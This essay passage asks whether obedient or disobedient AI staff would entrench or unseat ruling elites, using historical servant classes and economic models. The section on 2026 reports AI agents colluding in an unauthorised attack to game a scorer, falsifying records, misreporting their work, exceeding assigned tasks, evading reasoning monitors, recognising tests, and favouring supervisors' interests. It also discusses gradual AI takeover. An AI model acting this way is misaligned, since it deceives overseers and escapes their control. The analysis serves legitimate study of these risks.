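Automated forces would free a president from unwilling officers only if the forces themselves carried out his orders, as the no-desertion premise assumes. But designers could build AI staff to obey a named person, whoever holds a certain office, or the law. They could also fail and produce staff with aims of their own. Each possibility would protect a ruling class from some threats and expose it to others.

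### Servants without families

Long before computers, rulers looked for servants with no interests apart from their master's. They usually chose people without land, a faction or relatives at court.

The Ottoman sultans began building the Janissaries, an infantry corps of slaves, in the late fourteenth century. Every few years officials took boys from Christian villages, mostly in the Balkans, converted them to Islam, placed them with Turkish farming families to learn the language, and trained them as soldiers. The ablest went to the palace school and could rise to the highest offices. Sokollu Mehmed, who came from a Bosnian village, was grand vizier from 1565 to 1579. The sultans wanted a counterweight to the old Turkish families, but the system also brought peasants' sons into the ruling class in every generation.

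At first Janissaries could not marry while they served. The sultans relaxed that rule in the sixteenth century and then let sons join their fathers' corps. The corps grew from about 13,000 men in the 1570s to more than 35,000 by 1609. By the end of the seventeenth century the government had largely stopped taking boys, and many Janissaries kept shops or practised trades and treated their places in the corps as family property.

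Osman II blamed the Janissaries for a disappointing campaign against Poland in 1621. The next May, word spread in Istanbul that his planned pilgrimage to Mecca was a pretext for raising a new army in the provinces. The Janissaries and the palace cavalry revolted and put his uncle Mustafa back on the throne, and the new grand vizier had the seventeen-year-old Osman strangled. In 1807 the corps helped to depose Selim III, who had actually built a rival force. Mahmud II won over the artillery and the religious scholars before he moved against the Janissaries. When they mutinied in June 1826, he had their barracks shelled and abolished the corps. In more than four centuries no Janissary had become sultan. When they deposed a sultan, another member of the Ottoman family replaced him.

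Egypt's slave soldiers took the throne themselves. In the 1240s the sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of Turkish boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea and housed them in barracks on an island in the Nile. These Mamluks were his best troops when he died in November 1249, during a war against French crusaders. His son Turanshah succeeded him and began giving the best posts to his own followers. The Mamluks killed him in May 1250, and one of their commanders soon became sultan. Mamluks governed Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. They generally kept their own sons out of the slave regiments and went on buying boys from abroad, so for more than 250 years Egypt's ruling class renewed itself largely with foreigners who had arrived as slaves.

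The late Tang emperors of China relied on eunuchs, who could not father children. After a general's rebellion in 755 nearly destroyed the dynasty, the emperors stopped trusting generals, and in 796 the emperor Dezong gave two eunuchs permanent command of the palace armies. Eunuchs also carried documents between the emperor and his ministers. From the 820s they chose most of the emperors, and they murdered at least one. In 835 the emperor Wenzong and his ministers set a trap to kill the leading eunuchs. The eunuchs noticed armed men behind a curtain, seized the emperor and had their troops slaughter the ministers and more than a thousand others. Wenzong later complained that his household slaves controlled him. A warlord massacred the eunuchs in 903 and ended the dynasty four years later.

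The Catholic Church had its own reasons for requiring celibacy, but kings also found it useful because a bishop could not leave his lands to a son. German rulers from Otto I onwards therefore gave bishops powers that they hesitated to give dukes. In 1139 a church council declared priests' marriages invalid. A celibate clergy has to recruit from other people's families, which allows outsiders to join, although popes routinely made their nephews cardinals until 1692. Celibacy did not guarantee obedience to kings. In 1162 Henry II of England made his chancellor, Thomas Becket, archbishop of Canterbury, expecting him to serve loyally in both posts. Becket resigned as chancellor and spent the rest of his life defending the Church's courts against the king.

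### What made these servants powerful

| Staff | Arms | Heirs | Pay or property | Common identity | Control of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janissaries | Yes | Sons, from the later 1500s | Wages, then shops and trades | Shared training and barracks | Little |
| Mamluks before 1250 | Yes | Few | Pay from the sultan | Bought and trained together | Little |
| Late Tang eunuchs | Command of the palace armies | Adopted sons | Gifts and estates | Life at court | Documents to and from the emperor |
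| Catholic clergy | Very few | None in law | Church lands and tithes | Ordination, Latin, their own courts | Records and literacy |
| AI staff running an office | Where they operate weapons | None, but owners can copy them | None | Often copies of one model | Nearly all files and reports |

The Mamluks and the eunuchs took control without children to succeed them, although rulers worried most about heirs. The Janissaries were already dangerous in 1446, when they first rebelled over their pay, more than a century before their sons could join. Having heirs gave them more to lose, which made them harder to reform.

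All three groups that removed rulers had soldiers close to the ruler and enough solidarity to act together. They were most dangerous when a ruler threatened to replace them, as Turanshah, Osman and Wenzong did. The clergy had solidarity but few soldiers, so a pope could declare a king deposed but needed other princes to do the fighting.

AI staff would have arms in any force they operated, and they would control information more completely than the eunuchs, since they would write the reports as well as carry them. They would have no wages to defend. A ruler could also prevent them from building up traditions over generations because, unlike Janissaries, they could be reset. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a well-tested state for any work that doesn't need a long memory. There is now some evidence on whether AI staff would act together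 and whether they would have a motive to.

### How obedient AI agents were in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with one another and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Many had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) quotes the agents' reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

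The agents had no shared training camp or barracks, but within days they were dividing up work and assigning tasks to one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The numbers are approximate because the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI tools that they call unreliable. But it is hard to explain the whole episode as a counting error, and it shows that separating AI systems may not stop them from cooperating.

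Their motive was different from the Janissaries'. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They were trying to pass the test they had been given, by means their employer had not authorised. Henry II had similar servants. In 1170 four of his knights heard him rage about Becket, took it as a wish to have him dead, and murdered the archbishop in his cathedral. The king had to do public penance. Such servants can ruin their master by starting a war or a scandal, but they are not trying to take his place.

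METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months before the July incident, makes the same distinction. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete the work or appear to complete it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorised operation, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust operations to become much more plausible within months.

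Companies were still struggling to make their models obey later in the year. In September OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model before the planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its actions, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. The company released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that by then the company had resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, but only once it had cut off their internet access.

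*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on its new model. According to the report, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a system does what its designers intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A minister whose staff did the same would learn late that a policy was failing.

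Such results bear on the case for obedient AI. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people, but gives three reasons this could change. Designers could build AI systems with a single purpose, whereas people also want status and survival. They could test the systems in thousands of simulated crises, which nobody can do with a general. And they might learn to read a system's thoughts. But OpenAI's report says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A system that recognises that a coup is simulated may behave well in the simulation but badly in a real coup.

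The problem may not be permanent. In the Korea Times article, the economist Daron Acemoglu blames the way companies train their models. He argues that companies reward models for narrow scores such as task completion and user approval, which teaches them to cheat, and he sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control. He may be right, and a government with time and money could train its AI staff more carefully than companies racing one another. On the evidence of 2026, however, a ruler who replaced his officers with AI agents would be taking on staff that sometimes exceed their orders and misreport what they did.

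### Whether AI systems could become an elite

An AI system that ran a tax office better than any official would belong to Pareto's governing elite, because it would have high ability and play a considerable part in government. Albania's AI minister, Diella, would not qualify, since it has the title but lacks both the ability and the influence.

A better test of who rules than the staff's ability is what happens when the staff and their controllers want different things. A brilliant secretary who always does what the minister wants adds to the minister's power and has none of her own. Suppose the controllers decide to abolish a tax that their AI staff would rather keep. The controllers rule if the tax is abolished, but if it stays and they can't make the staff give in, the AI systems are the ruling class, regardless of who signs the laws.

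If AI staff served themselves and took power from the human elite, that would itself be a case of circulation. It would be the most complete kind of displacement, because the new elite's power would rest on a basis that no earlier elite had. Humans would have no further part in the process, but AI systems might still displace one another as rival companies' models or newer versions took over the work of older ones.

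AI staff could take power without a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human power in which competition pushes institutions to hand more decisions to AI, which soon works too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. The Frankish kings of the seventh and eighth centuries lost power in a similar way. Their household managers, called the mayors of the palace, took over the army and the royal estates while the kings went on reigning. In 751 the mayor Pepin deposed the last of these kings and took the title, but by then his family had governed for decades.

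Pepin had a strong reason to want the crown because he could pass it on. AI systems might run everything without ever wanting a title, and the human ruling class could then keep its offices and ceremonies indefinitely. Historians who looked only at who held office would find no change, even though power had passed to the AI systems.

*AGI and Lock-in* also considers what happens if developers keep building more capable systems without learning to align them. It concludes that the result would probably be permanent rule by misaligned AI rather than ordinary human politics with its usual turnover. So even if the no-desertion premise fails because AI agents are disobedient, it doesn't follow that human elites would go on circulating. That would happen only if people noticed the disobedience and refused to hand over the important jobs, as OpenAI did on a small scale when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

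### Staff that serve a person

If developers learn to make AI staff obedient, they will face Acemoglu's question to the industry: "Which humans? Whose objectives?" The simplest answer is that the staff would serve a single person.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI staff that are loyal to their principal, the person they work for, but have no respect for the law as such. They break the law whenever they expect the benefit to their principal to outweigh the consequences of getting caught. A court can send human officials to prison or make them pay damages, which gives them a further reason for caution that AI systems lack.

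They illustrate this with a prison. A prisoner must take a medicine every day for a month or lose his sight. To punish him for an insult, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. In the United States the prisoner could sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state would probably pay. If an AI warden sent the same forged note, the prisoner couldn't sue it, because it isn't a person under the statute. He couldn't blame the medical staff, whom it deceived, and in some states he couldn't sue the state either, which would leave him with nobody to hold responsible.

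If staff were loyal to a ruler personally, they would protect him even after he had lost the right to rule. He could lose an election, or a vote in his own party, and keep the army. The German army moved toward personal loyalty in August 1934, when its soldiers stopped swearing loyalty to the people and the fatherland and swore it to Adolf Hitler by name.

On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb under Hitler's conference table and flew to Berlin to take over the government. The conspirators used an existing plan, code-named Valkyrie, under which the reserve army would secure the capital if unrest broke out. They announced that Hitler was dead and sent the orders through the proper channels. Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion, obeyed and sealed off the government quarter. But Hitler had survived. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, put Remer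 on the telephone with Hitler, who asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer did, and turned his troops against the conspirators.

Remer was unknowingly helping to overthrow the regime as long as he obeyed the office above him, but his loyalty to one man saved the regime. AI staff with that kind of loyalty would need a better way to identify their ruler than a voice on the telephone, which software can now imitate. Whether they used a cryptographic key, a scan of his body or something else, a rival could take control of the whole state by capturing it, or by capturing the ruler and forcing him to use it.

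Apart from that danger, personal loyalty does more than any other kind to keep a ruling group in place, since its members stay as long as the ruler wants them. But he may come to want different people. In AD 97 the elderly Roman emperor Nerva adopted Trajan, a general from Spain unrelated to him, as his heir. Outsiders could still enter a ruling class whose AI staff served one man, but only if he or his chosen successor let them in.

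### Staff that serve an office

Most states want their officials to serve whoever lawfully holds an office. Max Weber (1864–1920), the German sociologist and Michels's mentor, gave the classic account of this arrangement in *Economy and Society* (1922). He described a modern bureaucracy as a body of trained, salaried officials who hold defined posts, work from written files and follow general rules. They do not own their offices, and they owe their duty to the post rather than to the person above them.

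Weber saw that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it. An enemy who occupies a country needs to replace only the top officials, and the rest carry on, because everyone, including the enemy, needs the work done. He thought this had changed how power passes from one group to another, because rebels could no longer build a new administration from nothing and had to capture the existing one. His example was France, where coups had replaced revolutions. Napoleon created the French system of prefects, who govern the country's departments for the central government, in 1800. By 1875 the system had served two emperors, three kings and three republics.

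But each new French regime replaced many of the prefects because it did not trust men the last one had appointed. AI staff that obeyed whoever held an office would make these purges unnecessary. They would also spare a new government the resistance that human officials can put up. When the Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd in 1917, officials at the ministries and the State Bank stopped work for weeks. If such AI staff had done those jobs, Lenin would have had a working government immediately.

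New rulers would also depend less on their predecessors' experts. Weber thought that a minister is an amateur among the professionals in his own department, and that officials protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret. He noted that officials frustrated even Frederick the Great's decrees on serfdom. If AI staff shared everything they knew with anyone who took office, a party of complete outsiders could govern as competently as people who had spent their lives in power. AI staff who served an office would therefore make it easier for one ruling group to replace another, which is the opposite of what the argument about AI implies.

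How much easier AI staff would make it to seize an office depends on how they decide who holds it. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, occupied Berlin with the help of mutinous troops and declared himself chancellor. Civil servants in the ministries refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up within five days. He held the chancellor's building, but the people needed to carry out his orders did not accept him as chancellor. AI staff that took orders from any account with a chancellor's credentials would have served him at once, unless they also checked whether parliament had chosen him.

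AI staff would also give much more power to whoever held office. Bullock and colleagues expect agencies to rely less on the judgment of individual officials and to make more decisions at the level of the whole system. A minister could then change how a department treated every case by changing its instructions once, whereas today he has to persuade thousands of people. Those who lost office would have much more to fear, so an incumbent facing defeat would have a stronger motive to cancel the election. His staff would help him do it if they obeyed him simply because he held the office.

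AI staff that are loyal to an office favour turnover only if the people in office cannot control who holds it next. If the ministry that commands the AI staff also counts the votes, the incumbent can keep himself in office. To prevent this, the staff would have to check more than whether someone holds the title.

### Staff that serve the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should require such checks. Under their scheme, AI agents in sensitive jobs, especially in government, would serve their principals only within the law. Such an agent, if asked to arrest an opposition leader without grounds, would refuse, even if the order came from the president and nobody would find out. They think this is now practical because AI systems can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, so programmers needn't translate every rule into code.

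They suggest several ways to enforce the requirement. The government could bar AI systems from certain jobs unless they had proved themselves law-abiding. Courts could set aside directives from systems that were not law-abiding. Official AI systems could refuse to deal with uncertified ones, and chips might even be designed not to run them. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the main legal innovation is to treat AI agents as actors that have duties but not the full rights of a legal person. That would distinguish them from the Janissaries and eunuchs, who were legally slaves but acquired property and fought to keep it.

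*AGI and Lock-in* makes the more general point that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The same techniques that would let a dictator's aims outlast him could preserve a rule that the government must hold elections and obey the result. Coups and attempts to cancel elections would then fail because the AI staff would refuse to take part. Revolutions would fail too, including those against bad laws. New elites could still come to power by winning votes, and incumbents would find it harder to stop them than they do now.

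Service to the law is the most attractive of the four possibilities, but it faces the same technical obstacle as personal loyalty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that they were exceeding their assignment and continued. Developers who can't reliably make a system respect the limits of a test can't reliably make it respect a constitution or a dictator's wishes. If they learn to do one, they will probably be able to do the other. The customer will then choose between them, and a government that wants staff who will break the law for it is unlikely to choose staff who obey the law.

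A government that wants its AI staff to follow the law has to settle who decides what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the options. An AI system could rely on its own reading, but it might reach a conclusion that no court would accept and act on it everywhere at once. It could instead predict what a court would decide. That ties it to a human authority, but it would have to exclude some accurate predictions, such as that the judge will take a bribe or that the president will pardon everyone involved. Prediction is also little help with the many rules that bind a government but never come before a court.

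The US president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute could make his AI staff reject them. If it couldn't, law-following staff would adopt the president's interpretation of the law, which might differ little from obeying him. If judges had the final say, a single district judge could change the behaviour of every AI system in the government with one ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from across the country. That would make it harder for one faction to capture the process, though a faction that had appointed most of the judges would still be likely to hold a majority on most panels.

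For AI staff that serve the law, the facts can be as hard to establish as the law itself. The committee that removed Gorbachev in August 1991 claimed that he was too ill to govern, in which case the Soviet constitution allowed the vice-president to take over. The claim was false, but the conspirators had cut his telephone lines, so such staff in Moscow would have needed another way to check his health.

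The law can also close a ruling class to newcomers. Venice's Great Council adopted its 1297 restriction by a vote under its own rules. AI staff that followed Venetian law would have kept Boccono out of the chamber in 1300 as firmly as the nobles did. They would then have enforced the laws that reserved the best of the trade for noble families, and more strictly than any human customs officer. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and doubt that AI systems should always refuse to act unlawfully. But if designers allow some disobedience, someone has to decide how much.

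Rulers who can amend the law can legally abolish the rules that restrain them. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The government got the two-thirds majority the constitution required after arresting Communist deputies or driving them into hiding, and lining the chamber with stormtroopers. AI staff that applied the law strictly might have rejected the vote as coerced, but staff that only counted the votes would have accepted it and enforced Hitler's decrees as law.

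West Germany's constitution of 1949 tried to prevent a repetition, and comes close to the institution that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. Parliament can amend most of it, but no majority can abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The constitution also lets the Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to destroy the democratic order. AI staff that enforced such a constitution would be very hard to turn against it. They would also enforce the court's decisions about who may compete for power, and the established parties choose the court's judges. In 1952 the court banned the Socialist Reich Party, a neo-Nazi group that had begun to win seats in state parliaments and had Otto Ernst Remer among its leaders. Four years later it banned the Communists.

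## Rulers who no longer need able outsiders

AI staff, whoever they served, would also do work that rulers have had to recruit people from outside their own class to do. When Louis XIV began to govern in person in 1661, he kept the great nobles out of his inner council and relied on men like Jean-Baptiste Colbert, who came from a family of merchants in Reims. Colbert ran the king's finances and built up his navy. By the time he died in 1683, three of his daughters had married dukes, and his son then took over the navy.

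Competition between states makes rulers' need for able outsiders more urgent. In 1806 about nine in ten Prussian officers were nobles, and that October Napoleon routed their army in a single day. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, a farmer's son from Hanover, led the rebuilding. In August 1808 a new regulation opened officers' commissions to any man with enough education or, in wartime, enough courage. After the wars the nobles recovered much of what they had lost, and in 1860 they still made up about two-thirds of the officer corps.

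The second premise of the argument about AI is that no ruler will again need able outsiders, as Prussia's did, because machines will supply whatever ability the ruling class lacks.

### Why rulers avoid the ablest ministers

Rulers have always had to weigh a minister's ability against his loyalty, because an able minister is also better at betraying them. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A vizier was a chief minister in the Ottoman Empire and other Muslim states. In the model, an enemy of the ruler tries to bribe the vizier. An able vizier can tell whether the enemy is strong enough to win, so he knows when treason would benefit him, while a less able one has to guess and may be executed if he is wrong.

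A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose half of all plotters are strong enough to win with the vizier's help. His job is worth 100 gold pieces to him, a successful betrayal would bring him 150, and a failed one would leave him with nothing. If he judges plotters correctly with probability *p*, he can expect 150 × *p* from joining one who looks strong. A vizier who is right 60% of the time expects 90 gold pieces from betrayal and stays loyal, while one who is right 90% of the time expects 135 and changes sides.

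The ruler could try to keep the abler man by paying him more than 135, but a dictator can take back a reward once the danger has passed, and he can punish a traitor only if he survives the treason. Because this makes his promises and threats less credible, an insecure ruler often prefers the less able man.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a later model that he built with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja. In this model, the minister himself may seize power and then face the same problem with a minister of his own. According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), able ministers are more tempted to try because they would be better at preventing coups once they ruled.

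In the model, there are three kinds of ruler. An incompetent ruler who gains great wealth from office tends to rule alone. Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda in the 1970s, had no regular deputy and often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers who take a deputy choose someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov, who was competent but less able than Trotsky. Only a very able ruler can risk appointing a very able minister. Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his presidency on İsmet İnönü, who succeeded him.

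Those cases illustrate the model but don't test it. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 Moscow Times article by one of the two economists who wrote the 2011 paper, calls the model a "toy model", good for showing roughly how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

If the models are even roughly right, many dictators already keep the ablest outsiders at a distance and admit people like Molotov, a shop clerk's son from the provinces, instead. AI would threaten these people's route to the top at least as much as it would threaten that of the ablest outsiders.

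### A minister without ambitions

In the example of the vizier, his ability endangers the ruler only because he wants the plotter's gold. Suppose the ruler gives the job to an AI system that has no use for gold or office. The reward for betrayal falls from 150 to zero, so the expected reward is zero whether the minister judges correctly 60% of the time or 99%. The ruler no longer has to give up ability to get loyalty, and he can choose the ablest minister available. The danger in Gehlbach's model disappears too, because the minister does not seek to become the ruler. With such ministers, Amin could have had a deputy, and Stalin could have had talents like Trotsky's without fearing a rival. A ruler who filled every state post this way would have what Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* calls a "singularly loyal" workforce.

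The calculation assumes that the AI minister is obedient, which the agents of 2026 often were not. A plotter who couldn't bribe the minister could still bribe the engineer who maintains it. An AI minister's loyalty might also do harm. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports tests of eight frontier models from different laboratories, each placed in an organisation and reporting to a human supervisor. The models' recommendations favoured the supervisor's personal interests without being told to, even at the organisation's expense. The bias was stronger when a model reported to the chief executive than when it reported to the board or an external auditor, which suggests that the models were responding to whom they worked for and not only to the facts of the case.

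An AI minister with this bias might never betray its ruler but might still recommend a war that suited his reputation and ruined his country. Human advisers already do this. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a ruler whose repression makes it more dangerous for him to lose office. He then cares even more about loyalty and even less about competence, and makes worse decisions. AI might give such a ruler competent advisers who still tell him what he wants to hear.

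The bias might also lead an AI system that reported to the defence minister to favour the minister, so a ruler who wanted all the loyalty for himself would need every department's AI to report to him. But the experiments tested recommendations, and a model that slants its advice in its supervisor's favour might still refuse to help him stage a coup.

Rulers also admit people for reasons unrelated to ability. Venice sold seats on its Great Council to pay for a war. Sometimes rulers need their opponents' cooperation. In another model on the American Economic Association's programme, Zanhui Liu and colleagues consider two parties that run a productive regime together, where the party out of power can stop cooperating if the other refuses to compromise. In this model, the parties must take turns in power to keep cooperating in the long run. Liu and colleagues use it to explain how Whigs and Tories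 alternated in England between 1688 and 1830. If AI staff supplied everything the party out of power used to contribute, the party in power would no longer have this reason to give it a turn.

The second premise therefore covers more than talent, because AI could also replace outsiders' money and cooperation. But it shows only that rulers would not need outsiders. Rulers could still marry them, befriend them or adopt them as heirs.

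### When money can buy talent

Owners of capital depend on other people's ability as well, and at present they aren't very good at buying it. In 1898 the US War Department gave $50,000 to Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, to build a flying machine. The machine fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again on 8 December. Nine days later Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers who had spent about $1,000 of their own money, flew at Kitty Hawk. An investor who wanted to hire the next Wrights would have to recognise them, outbid everyone else who had, and persuade them to work on his project instead of theirs.

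AI that could do all human work would remove these difficulties. Once one system had proved good at designing aircraft, anyone with enough computers could run a thousand copies, none of which would have a project of its own. People with money could then buy ability whenever they wanted it, so able people without money would have nothing to sell.

The blogger L Rudolf L concludes that AI would make society static. Scott Alexander, another blogger, summarises the argument before answering it in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. In this argument, AI takes over all labour, including starting companies, so nobody can rise by working. AI gives everyone about equally good investment advice, so all fortunes grow at about the same rate and their ranking doesn't change. Governments share less wealth because they no longer need an educated workforce to compete with other states. Rudolf's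 best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives well but people have influence only because of what they or their relatives did before AI arrived.

Even if the ranking of fortunes stopped changing, voters with no capital could still elect one another and tax the rich, so the ruling class would not necessarily be closed. Rudolf's argument supports the second premise only if the owners of capital also control the government, or if governments become so dependent on them that elections stop mattering.

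### Inherited wealth under full automation

Trammell and Patel (2025) work out the economics in more detail in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, starting with Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality grows from one generation to the next unless a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich saved more, the return on each new machine fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income therefore stayed between about 20% and 40% in developed countries.

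This correction would stop under full automation, which they define as machines being able to produce every good and service and capital being abundant. Adding machines would no longer create a need for more workers, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that if, after full automation, everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the figure for income might settle around 0.95. The highest recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

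They expect inequality to keep growing beyond that level, because the rich save more and can buy investments that others can't. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% at the end of 2025.

For the circulation of elites, the most important change is the end of "wealth churn". New firms now grow partly by taking customers from old ones, and their founders and early employees keep much of the gain, so big new fortunes don't all go to those who were already the biggest investors. If the entrepreneur is an AI system, it is capital, and its owner keeps what it earns.

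A family's fortune would then shrink relative to others mainly when somebody squandered it, and neither that person nor their children could earn the money back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect families to rely more on trusts, and perhaps on AI systems committed to a fixed policy, to stop heirs from spending. In the long run, nearly everything would belong to the families that started richest, saved most, bound their heirs to do the same, and took about the right amount of risk. For the right amount of risk, they refer to the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. A family that takes much less risk than this falls behind, and one that takes much more is likely to go bust.

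They make no prediction about when full automation will arrive, and their conclusion holds only if nobody taxes capital heavily and progressively.

### Whether an idle ruling class would fall

The owners in this future would do nothing useful themselves, and Mosca thought that a ruling class declines when society stops needing its services. Alexis de Tocqueville had described such a class in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856). By the eighteenth century, royal officials called intendants governed the French provinces in place of the nobles, who still collected dues from the peasants and had tax exemptions. Tocqueville thought the peasants resented these privileges more because they no longer got anything in return. In August 1789 the National Assembly voted to abolish most of the privileges.

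Kuwait's ruling family, the Al Sabah, by contrast, stopped needing merchants' money after oil exports began in 1946. Until then the family had depended heavily on it, and many of the merchants were in the pearl trade. In 1938 the merchants won an elected council, but the emir shut it down that same year. Jill Crystal argues in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that the merchants later gave up their claim to a share of power in return for a share of the oil wealth, while the emir's relatives took the most important ministries. Foreigners came to do much of the country's work. Iraq drove out the Al Sabah in August 1990, but a US-led coalition restored them the next year, and they still rule.

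The French nobles did not control the intendants, who answered to the king, but the Al Sabah controlled Kuwait's oil. Mosca's theory can explain both cases if control over something society needs protects a class, whether or not its members work. The owners of AI would then be safe as long as nobody else could supply the same services. Kuwait is only a rough parallel, because its ruling family also governs and spends heavily to keep citizens content.

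Owners can also lose control of property they don't understand. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines software taking over investment, management and labour together, leaving "intelligent corporations controlled by nobody but themselves". Shareholders in such a company might receive dividends but be unable to change anything it did, much like the Frankish kings who kept the throne while their household managers governed.

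If machines supplied both cunning and force, which Pareto thought few people combine, the owners' heirs would need neither. They would still have to decide to use the machines, and Pareto would have asked whether they had the character to do so. On 10 August 1792, about 900 Swiss Guards were defending the Tuileries palace in Paris against thousands of armed revolutionaries when Louis XVI, who had taken refuge with the Legislative Assembly, ordered them to stop firing. They obeyed, the revolutionaries killed about 600 of them, and the Assembly suspended the king the same day.

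AI troops that obeyed perfectly would have stopped firing too. A founder could prevent this by leaving standing orders that his heirs could not revoke, however soft-hearted they became. If he left them a choice, the kind of decay Pareto described could still end their rule, because they might refuse to shoot or might let outsiders in out of kindness.

### What could still bring in new people

Even if AI made labour cheap, resources such as advanced chips, electricity and land would remain scarce, and new groups might gain power by controlling them. Power has shifted among owners of capital before. From the late 1870s, cheap American grain drove down farm rents in England, and landowners lost influence relative to bankers and manufacturers.

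Chip factories and power stations are capital, so people with large fortunes could buy them, and with good advice they would buy early. An outsider would gain only if he already owned something scarce before its price rose. Land may offer the best chance of that. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at no more than about 5% of world income today, but they expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Pasture in Montana costs around $920 an acre, so 400 acres cost less than the median American house. Families who bought some now might one day become a new landed class, but they could wait a very long time, and a tax might well take their gains or a better-informed buyer might well buy the land before them.

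New technology has also unseated many incumbents, often because they were reluctant to use it. Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera in 1975, but the company made its money from film and went bankrupt in 2012. Kodak had plenty of talent, so AI engineers would not have saved it unless its managers had been willing to damage its film business.

Rich firms also often lose to poorer ones. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but OpenAI, a far smaller company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. This upset changed who was rich less than it seems to have, because Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and so part of the gain went to the shareholders of one of the world's richest companies. Firms can rise and fall quickly while mostly the same people own them. This would be more common under full automation,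 because there would be no founders or early employees to take a share.

Property might not survive. According to *on owning galaxies*, expecting to one day exchange shares in OpenAI for moons and galaxies shows a lack of imagination. In February 1918, the Bolsheviks surprised Russian investors by cancelling the tsar's debts, and neither patience nor prudent risk-taking got their money back. If property claims were cancelled in the same way after AI, Trammell and Patel's forecast would fail. Rank would then depend on who commanded the AI staff, and the new rulers might be just as hard to replace.

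Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that ranks would become permanent, though he calls several of them science fiction. Two of them are that AI might kill everyone, or might rule benevolently and level people's fortunes. Both would end human rule rather than keep it open to newcomers. Two more are that people might have nothing left to want, or might retire to virtual worlds where they can be as rich as they like. These might make people care less about rank, but they wouldn't give anyone a way into the ruling class.

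His point about space is similar. The galaxy has some 400 billion stars and Earth has about 3,000 billionaires, so a typical colonist might never meet anyone richer than himself. If each billionaire ruled a planet and competed for settlers, ordinary people could choose their ruler by moving, but they still couldn't become rulers themselves.

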